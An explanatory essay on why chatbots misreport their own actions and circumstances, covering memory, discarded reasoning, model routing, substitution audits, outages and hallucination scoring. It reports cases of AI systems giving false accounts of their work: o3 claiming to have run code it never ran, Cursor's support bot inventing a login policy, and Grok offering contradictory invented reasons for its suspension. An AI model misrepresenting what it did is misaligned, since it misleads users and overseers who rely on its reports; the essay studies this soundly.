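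Stored memories add notes from other conversations to the context. A 9,000-token chat about a wedding might produce one 25-token note, such as "User is getting married in June and her aunt has a nut allergy." Twenty such notes take 500 tokens, which would reduce the space for the current conversation in the small context above from 5,000 tokens to 4,500.

The model receives the note without the conversation it came from. If the user says she never mentioned an aunt, the model can't look up what she wrote unless the product gives it a tool for searching old chats. It also can't tell when the note was written unless the software includes a date.

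If the user deletes the note about her aunt's allergy and asks the chatbot whether it still remembers the allergy, the model may answer no because the note is no longer in its context. She can't tell from this answer whether the provider has kept a copy elsewhere. But if she also mentioned the allergy earlier in the same chat, the model may still bring it up, and she could think the deletion had failed.

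In a product that saves memories through a tool, a chatbot's statement "I'll remember that" is true only if the model also requests the tool and the program stores the note. Without the request, the statement is as empty as ChatGPT's promise to report Brooks's conversation.

### Reasoning that disappears between turns

As in the earlier example of 2 + 2, software may drop a model's private reasoning once the model has answered, even when there is plenty of room to keep it. One sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another guide for developers, contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the visible answer and its formatting. If the software drops the reasoning, the model can no longer see 86% of what it wrote when the user asks how it reached its answer.

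In the June 2026 version of this guide, OpenAI gave discarding reasoning between the steps of a conversation as the general rule. It made an exception for tool use, where it recommended passing back the reasoning that came with a tool call so that the model could continue from it. By November, the general rule depended on the model:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, from 2025 | OpenAI's software discards it after each turn |
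| GPT-5.5 and other OpenAI reasoning models before GPT-5.6 | The software leaves it out by default |
| GPT-5.6 | The software includes whatever is available by default |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The developer can choose to include it |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released models | OpenAI tells developers to drop it after a completed answer, unless it led to a tool call |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. These rules apply to developers who use the models through the API, and ChatGPT could handle the same models differently.

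GPT-5.6 doesn't always receive its earlier reasoning either. The request has to give it access to the earlier responses, and OpenAI passes reasoning only between models of the same family. If a developer switches a conversation from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, the API leaves out the reasoning from before the switch, whatever the setting.

With other models, much depends on the app's developer. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, requires developers of tool-using agents to send the reasoning from earlier turns back with each new request if the model reasons between tool calls. If they forget, the model continues without it, and the user probably won't notice anything except a worse answer.

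OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. With o3, a user could reread a summary of reasoning that the model no longer had. GPT-5.6 may have access to its earlier reasoning, while the user still sees only a summary. A model with that access can draw on what it wrote earlier when it explains an answer, though the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer.

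### Code that o3 claimed to have run

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the research lab Transluce, reports that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Transluce tested the model in more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and others by AI models. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT, for instance on a laptop. Discarded reasoning is one possible cause of these false claims.

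In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large random prime number. It gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

Seventy-one is less than 7.1% of the conversations, since there were more than 1,000. Transluce was looking for this behavior and pressed the model about it, so this share doesn't estimate how often ordinary users got such answers.

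Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Some apply to language models in general, such as a tendency to produce plausible text or to go along with what the user seems to assume. Programmers often write that they ran something on their laptop, and this is usually true. A model that continues in the same style will make the same claim even though it has no laptop. Transluce also suggested that training might reward a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it, and that o3 might have been trained with tools that were missing in the tests.

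The hypothesis about discarded reasoning applies when a user asks o3 about an earlier answer. Suppose o3 guesses a number in its private reasoning and presents it as prime. By the time the user asks how it found the number, the software has removed that reasoning. The model has to explain the number without being able to look up where it came from, and "I ran a program" is a likely explanation for a number that long.

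This can account for some of the later excuses, but not for a false claim in the first reply, when the reasoning was still in the context and contained no result from any program. Even in later turns, the model's instructions described no code tool and the history contained no request to one, so it could have concluded that it had probably not run anything. Brooks's ChatGPT could have reasoned the same way about its missing reporting tool.

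Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT-series models did. The o-series models lose their reasoning between turns, which could explain the difference, but the two groups were also trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the causes. With the newer API setting, a researcher could run a cleaner test by asking GPT-5.6 the same follow-up questions with and without its earlier reasoning and counting the invented explanations in each case.

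Later models seem to make fewer claims of this kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It counted misrepresenting what the model had done as deception. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover more than invented code runs. GPT-5 came out before OpenAI began to keep reasoning between turns by default, so this change can't explain the improvement.

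## Model routing, from 2025

Classifiers, hidden instructions and trimming affect what text a model receives or whether its reply reaches the user, while a router only changes which model receives the text. OpenAI made routing a standard part of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, though the idea is older. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who dates the practice of combining several models to around 2018. He added that outsiders can't know whether GPT-4 already had a router.

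### How a router chooses a model

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its router. OpenAI has published the signals the router uses, such as a request to think hard. It continues to train the router on data about when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct.

A simple router of this kind could estimate how much a message would benefit from slow reasoning and apply a rule:

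if expected benefit ≥ threshold, send the message to the reasoning model

Suppose a question about the capital of Peru scores 0.02, a puzzle about train timetables scores 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The puzzle goes to the reasoning model. If the provider raises the threshold to 0.8 to save money, the same puzzle goes to the fast model, and the user may get a worse answer.

Other conditions can override the score. A user's plan and usage limits restrict which models are available. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider might divert requests when the chosen model is busy, although OpenAI doesn't list load among its router's signals. A safety classifier can also flag a message and send it to a more cautious model.

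The router's output identifies a model, and other software sends the conversation to that model, which writes the reply. The model can do this without an explanation in its context of why it received the message, and adding one could affect the reply. Even if the provider passed on the router's result, it might be only a score such as "0.7", because a program trained on users' behavior can produce a score without a reason.

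### The fault on GPT-5's first day

OpenAI promoted the router as a convenience, telling customers in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer had to choose the "right" model for each task. Goldman reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". Researchers told her that routing also lets a provider keep using older models for questions whose answers rarely change, and upgrade one model without retraining the rest.

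The router failed almost immediately. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and been out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised changes to the "decision boundary" so that people got the right model more often. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported the same explanation.

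Suppose a user asked ChatGPT that afternoon why its answers had become so poor. If the fast model answered, its input would have included the complaint and the earlier conversation, but no report that the router was down. The input would have been the same on a normal day if a working router had classified the question as easy. The model could have apologized or suggested that the question had been ambiguous, but it could not have identified the fault unless it searched the web and found a post about it.

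Users couldn't easily work it out either. Goldman writes that many had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, so they would naturally blame the model for a routing mistake. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined the results, which could introduce contradictions. He couldn't confirm this. If he was right, the question of which model wrote a reply may have no single correct answer.

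Altman promised to let Plus subscribers keep the older GPT-4o and to make it clearer which model was answering. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* supported showing the model's name, partly because users have little reason to trust a company to choose for them when it saves money by choosing the cheapest option. That suspicion is hard for outsiders to disprove because OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold that determines whether the router sends just the easy questions to a cheap model or too many questions.

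### Safety routing and Turley's promise

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced a different use of the router, which would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI explained that its reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

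By late September, paying users had noticed that ChatGPT was overriding their choice of model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In his statement, which Willison reproduces, Turley said it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. He wrote that the system routes each message separately, that a switch is temporary, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

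The Decoder reported that users were not notified when ChatGPT switched models. Some users had identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and one user's tests suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages were often sent to it. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that people could not turn the switching off at the time. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the model menu was "now basically UI theater".

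OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching to a safer model. A person in crisis may have chosen a model because it agrees with everything they write, and an opt-out would then remove the protection from the people who need it most. But this doesn't justify switching silently, because OpenAI could have labeled the safer model's reply. A label might upset someone who already feels rejected, though a sudden change in tone could do the same.

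In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber complained that the switch was not temporary and left them on a restricted model whatever the topic. Support staff attributed this to the safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug. The post is one unverified account, and asking ChatGPT would not have settled whether a bug was the cause.

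Turley's promise can be true if OpenAI's software adds the model's name to the context each time it sends a message, because the model can then repeat it. The context is a more reliable source for the name than training, since many models get their own names wrong.

Another forum post, *Issue: Silent model downgrade* (2026), offers some support for the promise. A Plus subscriber who had selected a GPT-5.6 reasoning model reported that the reply named GPT-5.5-mini as the current model. A debugging panel showed the same switch. If the post is accurate, ChatGPT named the model that was actually running. The post doesn't show whether the name came from the context or from training, and it concerns later models than those Turley was discussing.

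The promise covers only the "active" model, though. When the system routes each message separately, that is the model answering the question "Which model are you?", but the user may be asking because of an earlier reply that another model wrote.

### Three messages and two models

Suppose a user has selected GPT-4o, and the router sends only the second of three messages to GPT-5.

| Message | Model that replies | Earlier replies in its context |
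|---|---|---|
| "Help me write a toast for my sister's wedding." | GPT-4o | None |
| "I can't stop crying. Dad died in May and he won't be there." | GPT-5 | One, labeled "assistant" |
| "Your last reply sounded different. Who wrote it?" | GPT-4o | Two, both labeled "assistant" |

When GPT-4o receives the third message, both earlier replies have the same label that its own reply will get, so it will probably answer "I did", perhaps adding "I'm GPT-4o." It might also give the plausible explanation that it changed its tone because the subject was painful, even though it didn't write the reply.

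Adding "You are GPT-4o" to the system prompt would let ChatGPT name the active model, as Turley promised, but it would also make GPT-4o more likely to attribute the earlier reply to itself. To prevent that misattribution, the software would need to label each reply in the history with the model that wrote it, which would add only a few tokens per reply.

The router may also send the third message to a different model. The user's tests reported by The Decoder suggested that questions about the model's persona or awareness could trigger a switch, so asking whether the model has changed may cause it to change. If the question "Who wrote it?" went to GPT-5, GPT-5 might name itself and be right by luck, but it would probably give the same answer about the wedding toast and be wrong.

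A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Assume that the router diverts one message in ten, independently of the others, and that whichever model is answering always claims the previous reply. The claim is correct when the same model handled both messages:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

But if the router diverted the previous message, the claim is correct only when it also diverts the question, which happens 10% of the time. People are most likely to ask when a reply seemed odd, so the answers they get will be correct less than 82% of the time.

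### What remained of the router by late 2026

OpenAI began to scale back the router after four months, on 11 December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). In the release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI said it was removing automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI described this as a way to "maximise choice". The change probably also saved money, since fewer people would use the slower model if they had to select it.

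In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and slow answers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that choosing more effort should no longer feel like switching models. This removes one reason a chatbot might name the wrong model as the writer of a reply, because a model that says it wrote an earlier reply is correct if the same model wrote it with less effort.

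On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users, but said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes." According to *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from October, typing "think harder" no longer changed the thinking level for these users, though the original router had treated such a request as a signal. Someone who learned the trick in 2025 could still be using it a year later, and a model trained on articles from 2025 might still recommend it.

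Business customers kept a setting for automatic extra thinking, and usage limits still caused switches between models. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who used up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro was moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level.

By November, OpenAI had deleted the help page paragraph that mentioned safety switching. The paragraph also included the advice about "think harder", so its removal is weak evidence that safety switching had ended.

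### Fallback models for flagged requests

Anthropic's recent models use a narrower kind of routing, in which a flagged request may go to another Claude model. The replacement depends on the topic and on the model the user chose. This table combines the rules from Anthropic's help page for Opus and from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*:

| Model the user chose | Risky cybersecurity | Risky biology | Building advanced language models |
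|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Anthropic's apps notify the user of each switch, and the user can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. In June 2026, Anthropic apologized for hiding Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models, writing that it had "made the wrong trade-off". WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that flagged requests would from then on switch visibly to Opus 4.8, so users would not have to guess why an answer had changed. When Anthropic added a classifier for a newly reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards, its *Redeploying Fable 5* repeated the commitment to notify users.

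After a switch, Anthropic's apps stay on the replacement model until the user switches back. In the three-message example, the replacement would answer both the second and third messages. In its answer to the third, it could correctly say that it wrote the second reply, but not the first. If the user had switched back before sending the third message, the original model might wrongly say that it wrote the second reply.

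Developers who use Claude through the API have to turn fallbacks on if they want them. Anthropic then sends their software a record that lists the model that answered and every attempt, and includes a "fallback" block marking where one model's output ends and another's begins. The software must send this block back on the next turn, and the API uses its position to check the reasoning around it. The API can do this without showing the model either name, so the model may not know about the switch even though the block is in the request.

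After a fallback, the API stores the choice of replacement model for about an hour and can send later messages straight to that model. Those replies contain no fallback block, because no model declined a request on that turn. An app that shows a notice only when it finds a block would therefore announce the switch once, then display the replacement's later answers without a notice. To label them correctly, the app has to read the separate field that names the model.

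Anthropic's fallback switches models only when a classifier refuses a request. If the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an error. A switch is therefore easier to interpret than one in a system that also reroutes requests because of load or cost.

OpenAI has other ways to handle flagged requests. GPT-6 Astra, which subscribers can use in the company's coding product Codex, comes with monitoring for cases where the model may have misread its instructions. If one is detected, the system may pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that some risky biology and cybersecurity requests may be refused or need additional checks. A pause or refusal doesn't add another model's writing to the history, so it is easier to answer later questions about who wrote what.

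### Detecting a different model from outside

Anthropic's developers get a record of each switch. A dishonest company could sell access to an expensive model, run a cheaper one and list the expensive one in the record. Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how a customer could detect this through an API. The substitute might be from another model family, a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized copy, which stores its weights with less precision to save memory.

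The obvious test is to ask a model its name. The researchers asked original and quantized versions of four open models about their identity 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name and a developer. Fewer than 5% of the answers about size or quantization were right. A quantized copy has had the same training as the original, so it has learned the same name.

A company can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. When the researchers told Google's Gemma, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen that they were "LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", identification became much less accurate, though occasionally a model contradicted the instruction and named its real developer. A company cheating more carefully would recognize questions such as "What model are you?" and send only those to the genuine model, so the customer would get a truthful answer about a model that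 handles almost none of the work.

Statistical tests ignore what the model says about itself and compare its outputs with those of a known copy. One such test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. An auditor collects many replies from the known copy (P) and from the service (Q), then computes

MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

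In the Berkeley study, the similarity of two replies is the number of positions where their tokens match. Suppose each reply is one word. The genuine model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the substitute gives each answer 50% of the time. Two replies from the genuine model match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Two replies from the substitute match with probability 0.5, as do one reply from the genuine model and one from the substitute. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For two identical models it would be 0.

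Samples are noisy, so the auditor also needs to know how large a difference could arise by chance. A program pools the two sets of replies, splits them at random and recomputes the value, repeating this a thousand times in this study. If fewer than 5% of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

The test detected fewer than 20% of substitutions when smaller models were replaced with quantized copies, and often only about 5%, the false alarm rate expected for identical models. It worked better on larger models, but mixing in genuine replies weakened it. When only 20% of replies came from the quantized copy, detection fell to about chance.

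The formula explains why mixing is so hard to detect. If a service diverts a fraction f of its messages, the difference between its word frequencies and the genuine ones is multiplied by f, and MMD² is multiplied by f². With 20% diverted, the 0.18 in the example becomes 0.18 × 0.04 = 0.0072. A service that diverts a few messages for legitimate reasons is just as hard to detect this way. An auditor can do better by sending the kind of message likely to be diverted, as ChatGPT's users did with emotional prompts.

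The test can also wrongly flag an honest company. Cai and colleagues note that the same model can produce quite different outputs on different companies' software, and a server fault, like those at Anthropic in 2025, could also change the outputs. Auditing ChatGPT would be harder still, because hidden instructions and stored memories affect its replies, and no outsider has a copy of the complete system to compare them with.

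Other methods have similar weaknesses. Programs trained to tell models apart by their writing had scored about 98% in earlier work on unrelated models, but they got only 49% to 52% right when the Berkeley team used them to separate quantized copies from originals. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens is more sensitive, but it requires a copy of the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5. Some companies also don't release the probabilities.

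In 2026, researchers turned to partial substitution, in which a service uses a different model from the one it claims for only some requests. The one-word prompts in *Forty Questions* can show which model is answering. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. Its benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families. The paper tests whether a relay has replaced the claimed model, and tries to identify the replacement and estimate what share of requests it handles. A customer would want to know this share for a router too, but no single conversation can reveal it.

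A provider could instead prove which model it runs. Some recent chips have a protected area and can certify the software and weights inside it. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens per second, about 3% fewer than the 971 it produced without the protection. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to publish a reference for checking the certificate.

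## Invented reasons for outages and suspensions, 2025

A certificate could show a customer which model is running, but someone whose chatbot has just misbehaved usually asks the chatbot about it or writes to the company's support desk, which by 2025 was sometimes also a chatbot.

### The login policy that Cursor never had

In April 2025, Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding tool, kept logging out programmers who switched between computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked support about this got an email from "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the technology news site eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a "core security feature".

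Sam was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such policy. Michael Truell, a cofounder, corrected the email on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug. According to eWeek, he later traced the logouts to a security update. The bot's answer was roughly what a good guess would look like, since it correctly connected the logouts to security but wrongly presented them as intentional. Many software companies limit a subscription to one device, so if the bot had only the complaint and some general documentation, it could easily have produced that explanation. It would have needed a report of the faulty update to identify the actual cause.

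Answering "I don't know" would have done less damage than inventing a policy. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions when they heard about the policy, but they would probably have waited for a fix if they had been told about a bug. They also had little reason to send details that might have helped an engineer find the bug. Because the email came from the company's own support desk under a human name, customers had better grounds for believing it than they would for an ordinary chatbot's remarks about itself.

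Cursor kept using AI for support but now labels the replies AI writes. In December 2025, Nolan reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* Truell's claim that AI handled 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees. Employees can ask a colleague if an answer about company policy seems strange.

### Grok's accounts of its own suspension

On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account. Gizmodo (2025) reports that users timed the suspension at less than half an hour. When the account came back, people asked Grok what had happened. Over that day and the next, it gave at least five reasons for the suspension and also denied that the suspension had happened.

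Musk then wrote that it was "just a dumb error" and that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). The table compares Grok's answers with the first remark. It combines reports from AFP, Gizmodo and Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*.

| Grok's account | Does it fit "a dumb error"? |
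|---|---|
| It had written that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza | Yes, if X suspended it over that post by mistake |
| It had broken X's rules on hate speech | Only if the error was in Grok's posts and not in the suspension |
| Many users had reported its posts | Yes, if software acted on the reports automatically |
| Users had flagged incorrect answers | Yes, in the same way |
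| There had been a technical bug | Yes, as would almost any fault |
| There had been no suspension | No |

Musk's remark rules out few possible causes. AFP found no official explanation, and Al-Sibai looked for the original Gaza post without finding it, so outsiders can't tell whether one of Grok's reasons happened to be right. Musk's other remark is easier to accept, because Grok would have given the same mix of answers from the same context whatever the real cause was.

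Grok defended its denial by writing, "If [my account] were suspended, I couldn't reply to you!" The reply was decent evidence that the account was working at that moment, but the user was asking about a suspension that X had already lifted. When users showed Grok screenshots of the suspended account, it suggested several times that they were "fabricated". People do fake screenshots, and the model had no record of its account's status to check them against.

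Grok gave an AFP reporter a more elaborate story. It claimed that a July update had loosened its filters, that its blunt answers about Gaza had then triggered flags for hate speech, and that xAI had since adjusted its settings. It also wrote that Musk and xAI were "constantly fiddling with my settings" to avoid losing advertisers. Parts of this had some basis, since xAI had changed Grok's instructions that summer, but accurate background about July doesn't support a claim about what caused a suspension in August. AFP wrote that Grok "lashed out" at Musk, which makes it sound like an aggrieved employee who might have watched someone change the settings. Grok's model would at most have received the result of the change.

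### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, some users complained, correctly, that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults, none of which Claude could have identified from inside a conversation.

The first problem began on 5 August, when software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a longer context of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

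A small share of requests can affect many users. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has this chance of at least one error:

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 30%

The share of misrouted requests changed over time, and the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. One user could get a long run of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Asking Claude wouldn't have helped either of them, because the text the model receives doesn't include the server's configuration.

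The second fault did leave traces in the text. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the reply. A person writing in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

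If a user asked about the Thai word, Claude could find it in the conversation history and agree that it was out of place. But Claude would have no information about the server, so it might apologize for mixing up languages or suggest that the user had written Thai earlier. Mixing up languages is a much more common explanation in ordinary text than a misconfigured chip.

The third fault came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To avoid nonsense, the chatbot's software draws each word only from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities add up to a total such as 99%. The bug sometimes removed the most likely word from those candidates.

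Suppose the next word is "Paris" with a probability of 90%, "Lyon" with 6% and "Nice" with 4%. If the software loses "Paris", it has to choose between the other two, and it picks "Lyon" 60% of the time. The model then continues from "Lyon". The network had correctly favored "Paris", but the text contains no record that the software discarded it, so if the user objects, Claude can only explain the mistake as if the choice had been its own.

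Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Its engineers had logs and test equipment but still found the bug hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behavior changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

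Claude couldn't tell a user whether it had got worse since last week, because it had no sample of last week's answers to compare. Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't easily verify that, but a chatbot that blamed heavy demand would have contradicted the company without having any better information.

### How scoring encourages guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model gives a reason when it could say that it doesn't know. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and argues that pretraining produces hallucinations and later training fails to remove them.

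For the first part, they imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. They prove that, roughly,

share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of test items it sorts wrongly

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings, because spelling has patterns. It can't work out a birthday that never appears in its training data, because other people's birthdays give no clue to it. The share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how often this happens, since many such facts suggest that many more are missing altogether. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Two correction terms make the exact bound slightly weaker.

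The cause of a particular outage, like a person's birthday, can't be reliably inferred from general patterns. If the outage happened after training ended, the training data contains nothing about it, and earlier outages give only a rough idea of the likely cause.

This part of the argument doesn't show that invented answers are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Later training could make a chatbot say "I don't know" more often, but in the second part they argue that it often doesn't, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

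Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a model whose best guess has probability p of being right,

expected score from guessing = p − k × (1 − p)

Most tests set k at 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and silence earns 0, so guessing is better even when the model will probably be wrong. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess earns

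0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2

and silence is now clearly better. Guessing pays only when p is greater than k / (k + 1), which is 75% when k is 3.

A penalty for wrong answers can have a large effect on a whole test. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, and the second guesses and gets 8 of them right. Under the usual scoring, the second model scores 68 and the first scores 60. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the second model loses 96 points for its 32 wrong answers and scores −28, while the first still scores 60.

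Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with an error in it. The researchers want existing tests to state a confidence level t in the question and charge t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. At 50% the penalty is 1, and at 90% it is 9. (For 75%, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

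This would also apply to a chatbot's own failures, such as the missing reply in the earlier example, where an outage was the cause in 50% of cases. Under the usual scoring, a model should always blame an outage, which would earn half a point on average. If a wrong answer lost three points, always blaming an outage would average −1, so the model should say it can't tell.

The arithmetic is sound, but applying it to Grok or Cursor assumes that a model that learns to guess on exam questions will also guess about itself. Kalai and colleagues did not test this, and tests of mathematics and programming don't include questions such as why X suspended an account. Developers can also train with scores other than those of public tests. The scoring argument explains well why guessing persists in general, but there is less direct evidence for how much it contributed to any one of these cases.

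Once a model has guessed, it may also defend the guess. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, then backed up their answers with false claims. In a separate check, ChatGPT could recognize 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could recognize 87%, so the models had often supported a wrong answer with a claim they could identify as false. These models are old, but a chatbot that begins with "I was suspended because of Gaza" may similarly go on to cite flags, filters and advertisers in support, and it has no separate knowledge of the suspension with which to catch the error.

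Models could improve by admitting ignorance more often, but evidence of this from 2026 needs careful reading. *That's Embarrassing*, an article on the programming site freeCodeCamp, follows the Cursor story with one from April 2026 about a support chatbot at a friend's company. A secondhand anecdote can suggest that chatbots still invented answers, but not whether they did so less often. More frequent admissions of ignorance wouldn't necessarily show improvement either. If a model went from admitting ignorance on 10 of 100 questions to 50, the change would be a clear improvement if the 40 extra admissions replaced wrong answers, but a loss if they replaced right ones. A useful comparison between older and newer models would therefore count right answers, wrong answers and admissions separately, and include some questions the models have no way to answer.

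Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study whose researchers suggest asking chatbots how confident they are. Chatbots may misjudge their confidence, but when they say it is low, that is a good reason not to trust the answer.

### Questions that assume an answer

The wording of a question can further encourage a guess. "Why did you do that?" implies that the chatbot did it and had a reason. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on AI Weirdness, a blog about strange AI behavior, tested this by opening new conversations with ChatGPT and complaining about advice it had never given.

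A writer claimed that ChatGPT had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologized. It also apologized for recommending that someone trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, and it listed steps it said it was already taking to deal with the dinosaurs.

ChatGPT may have treated these as jokes and played along. The test with radishes is better evidence. The writer falsely complained that ChatGPT had recommended planting them too late in the season, a mistake a chatbot could easily have made. ChatGPT apologized and offered a sensible explanation, saying it had given generic advice about waiting until after the last frost, which suits tomatoes or beans better.

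If the bad advice about radishes had been in the conversation, ChatGPT could have reread it, found the error and corrected it, though its explanation for the error would still have been a guess. The blog therefore goes too far when it concludes that any apology or self-reflection from a chatbot is meaningless.

Users who asked Grok why X had suspended it built a similar assumption into their question. Asking for a name does the same. AFP reports that the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt in an earlier incident, and it named Musk as the "most likely" person. Although Grok hedged, a reader could still mistake the answer for inside information.

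### Different stories in different chats

The wording of the questions can't explain all of Grok's contradictions. "Yes, I was briefly suspended" and "No, it's not true" both look like answers to a question about whether the suspension had happened. The difference may come from the posts that preceded each question or from the random sampling that picks each word.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

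Suppose that, after "X suspended me because", a model blames a post about Gaza with a probability of 40%, hate speech rules with 25%, a bug with 20%, mass reports with 10% and a policy change with 5%. The chance that two users get the same story is

0.4² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² ≈ 28%

Two users asking the same model on the same day would therefore get different stories about 72% of the time. If five users asked, the chance that all got the same story would be about 1%. Each could post a screenshot of a confident answer, and together the screenshots would make it look as if the chatbot kept changing its explanation.

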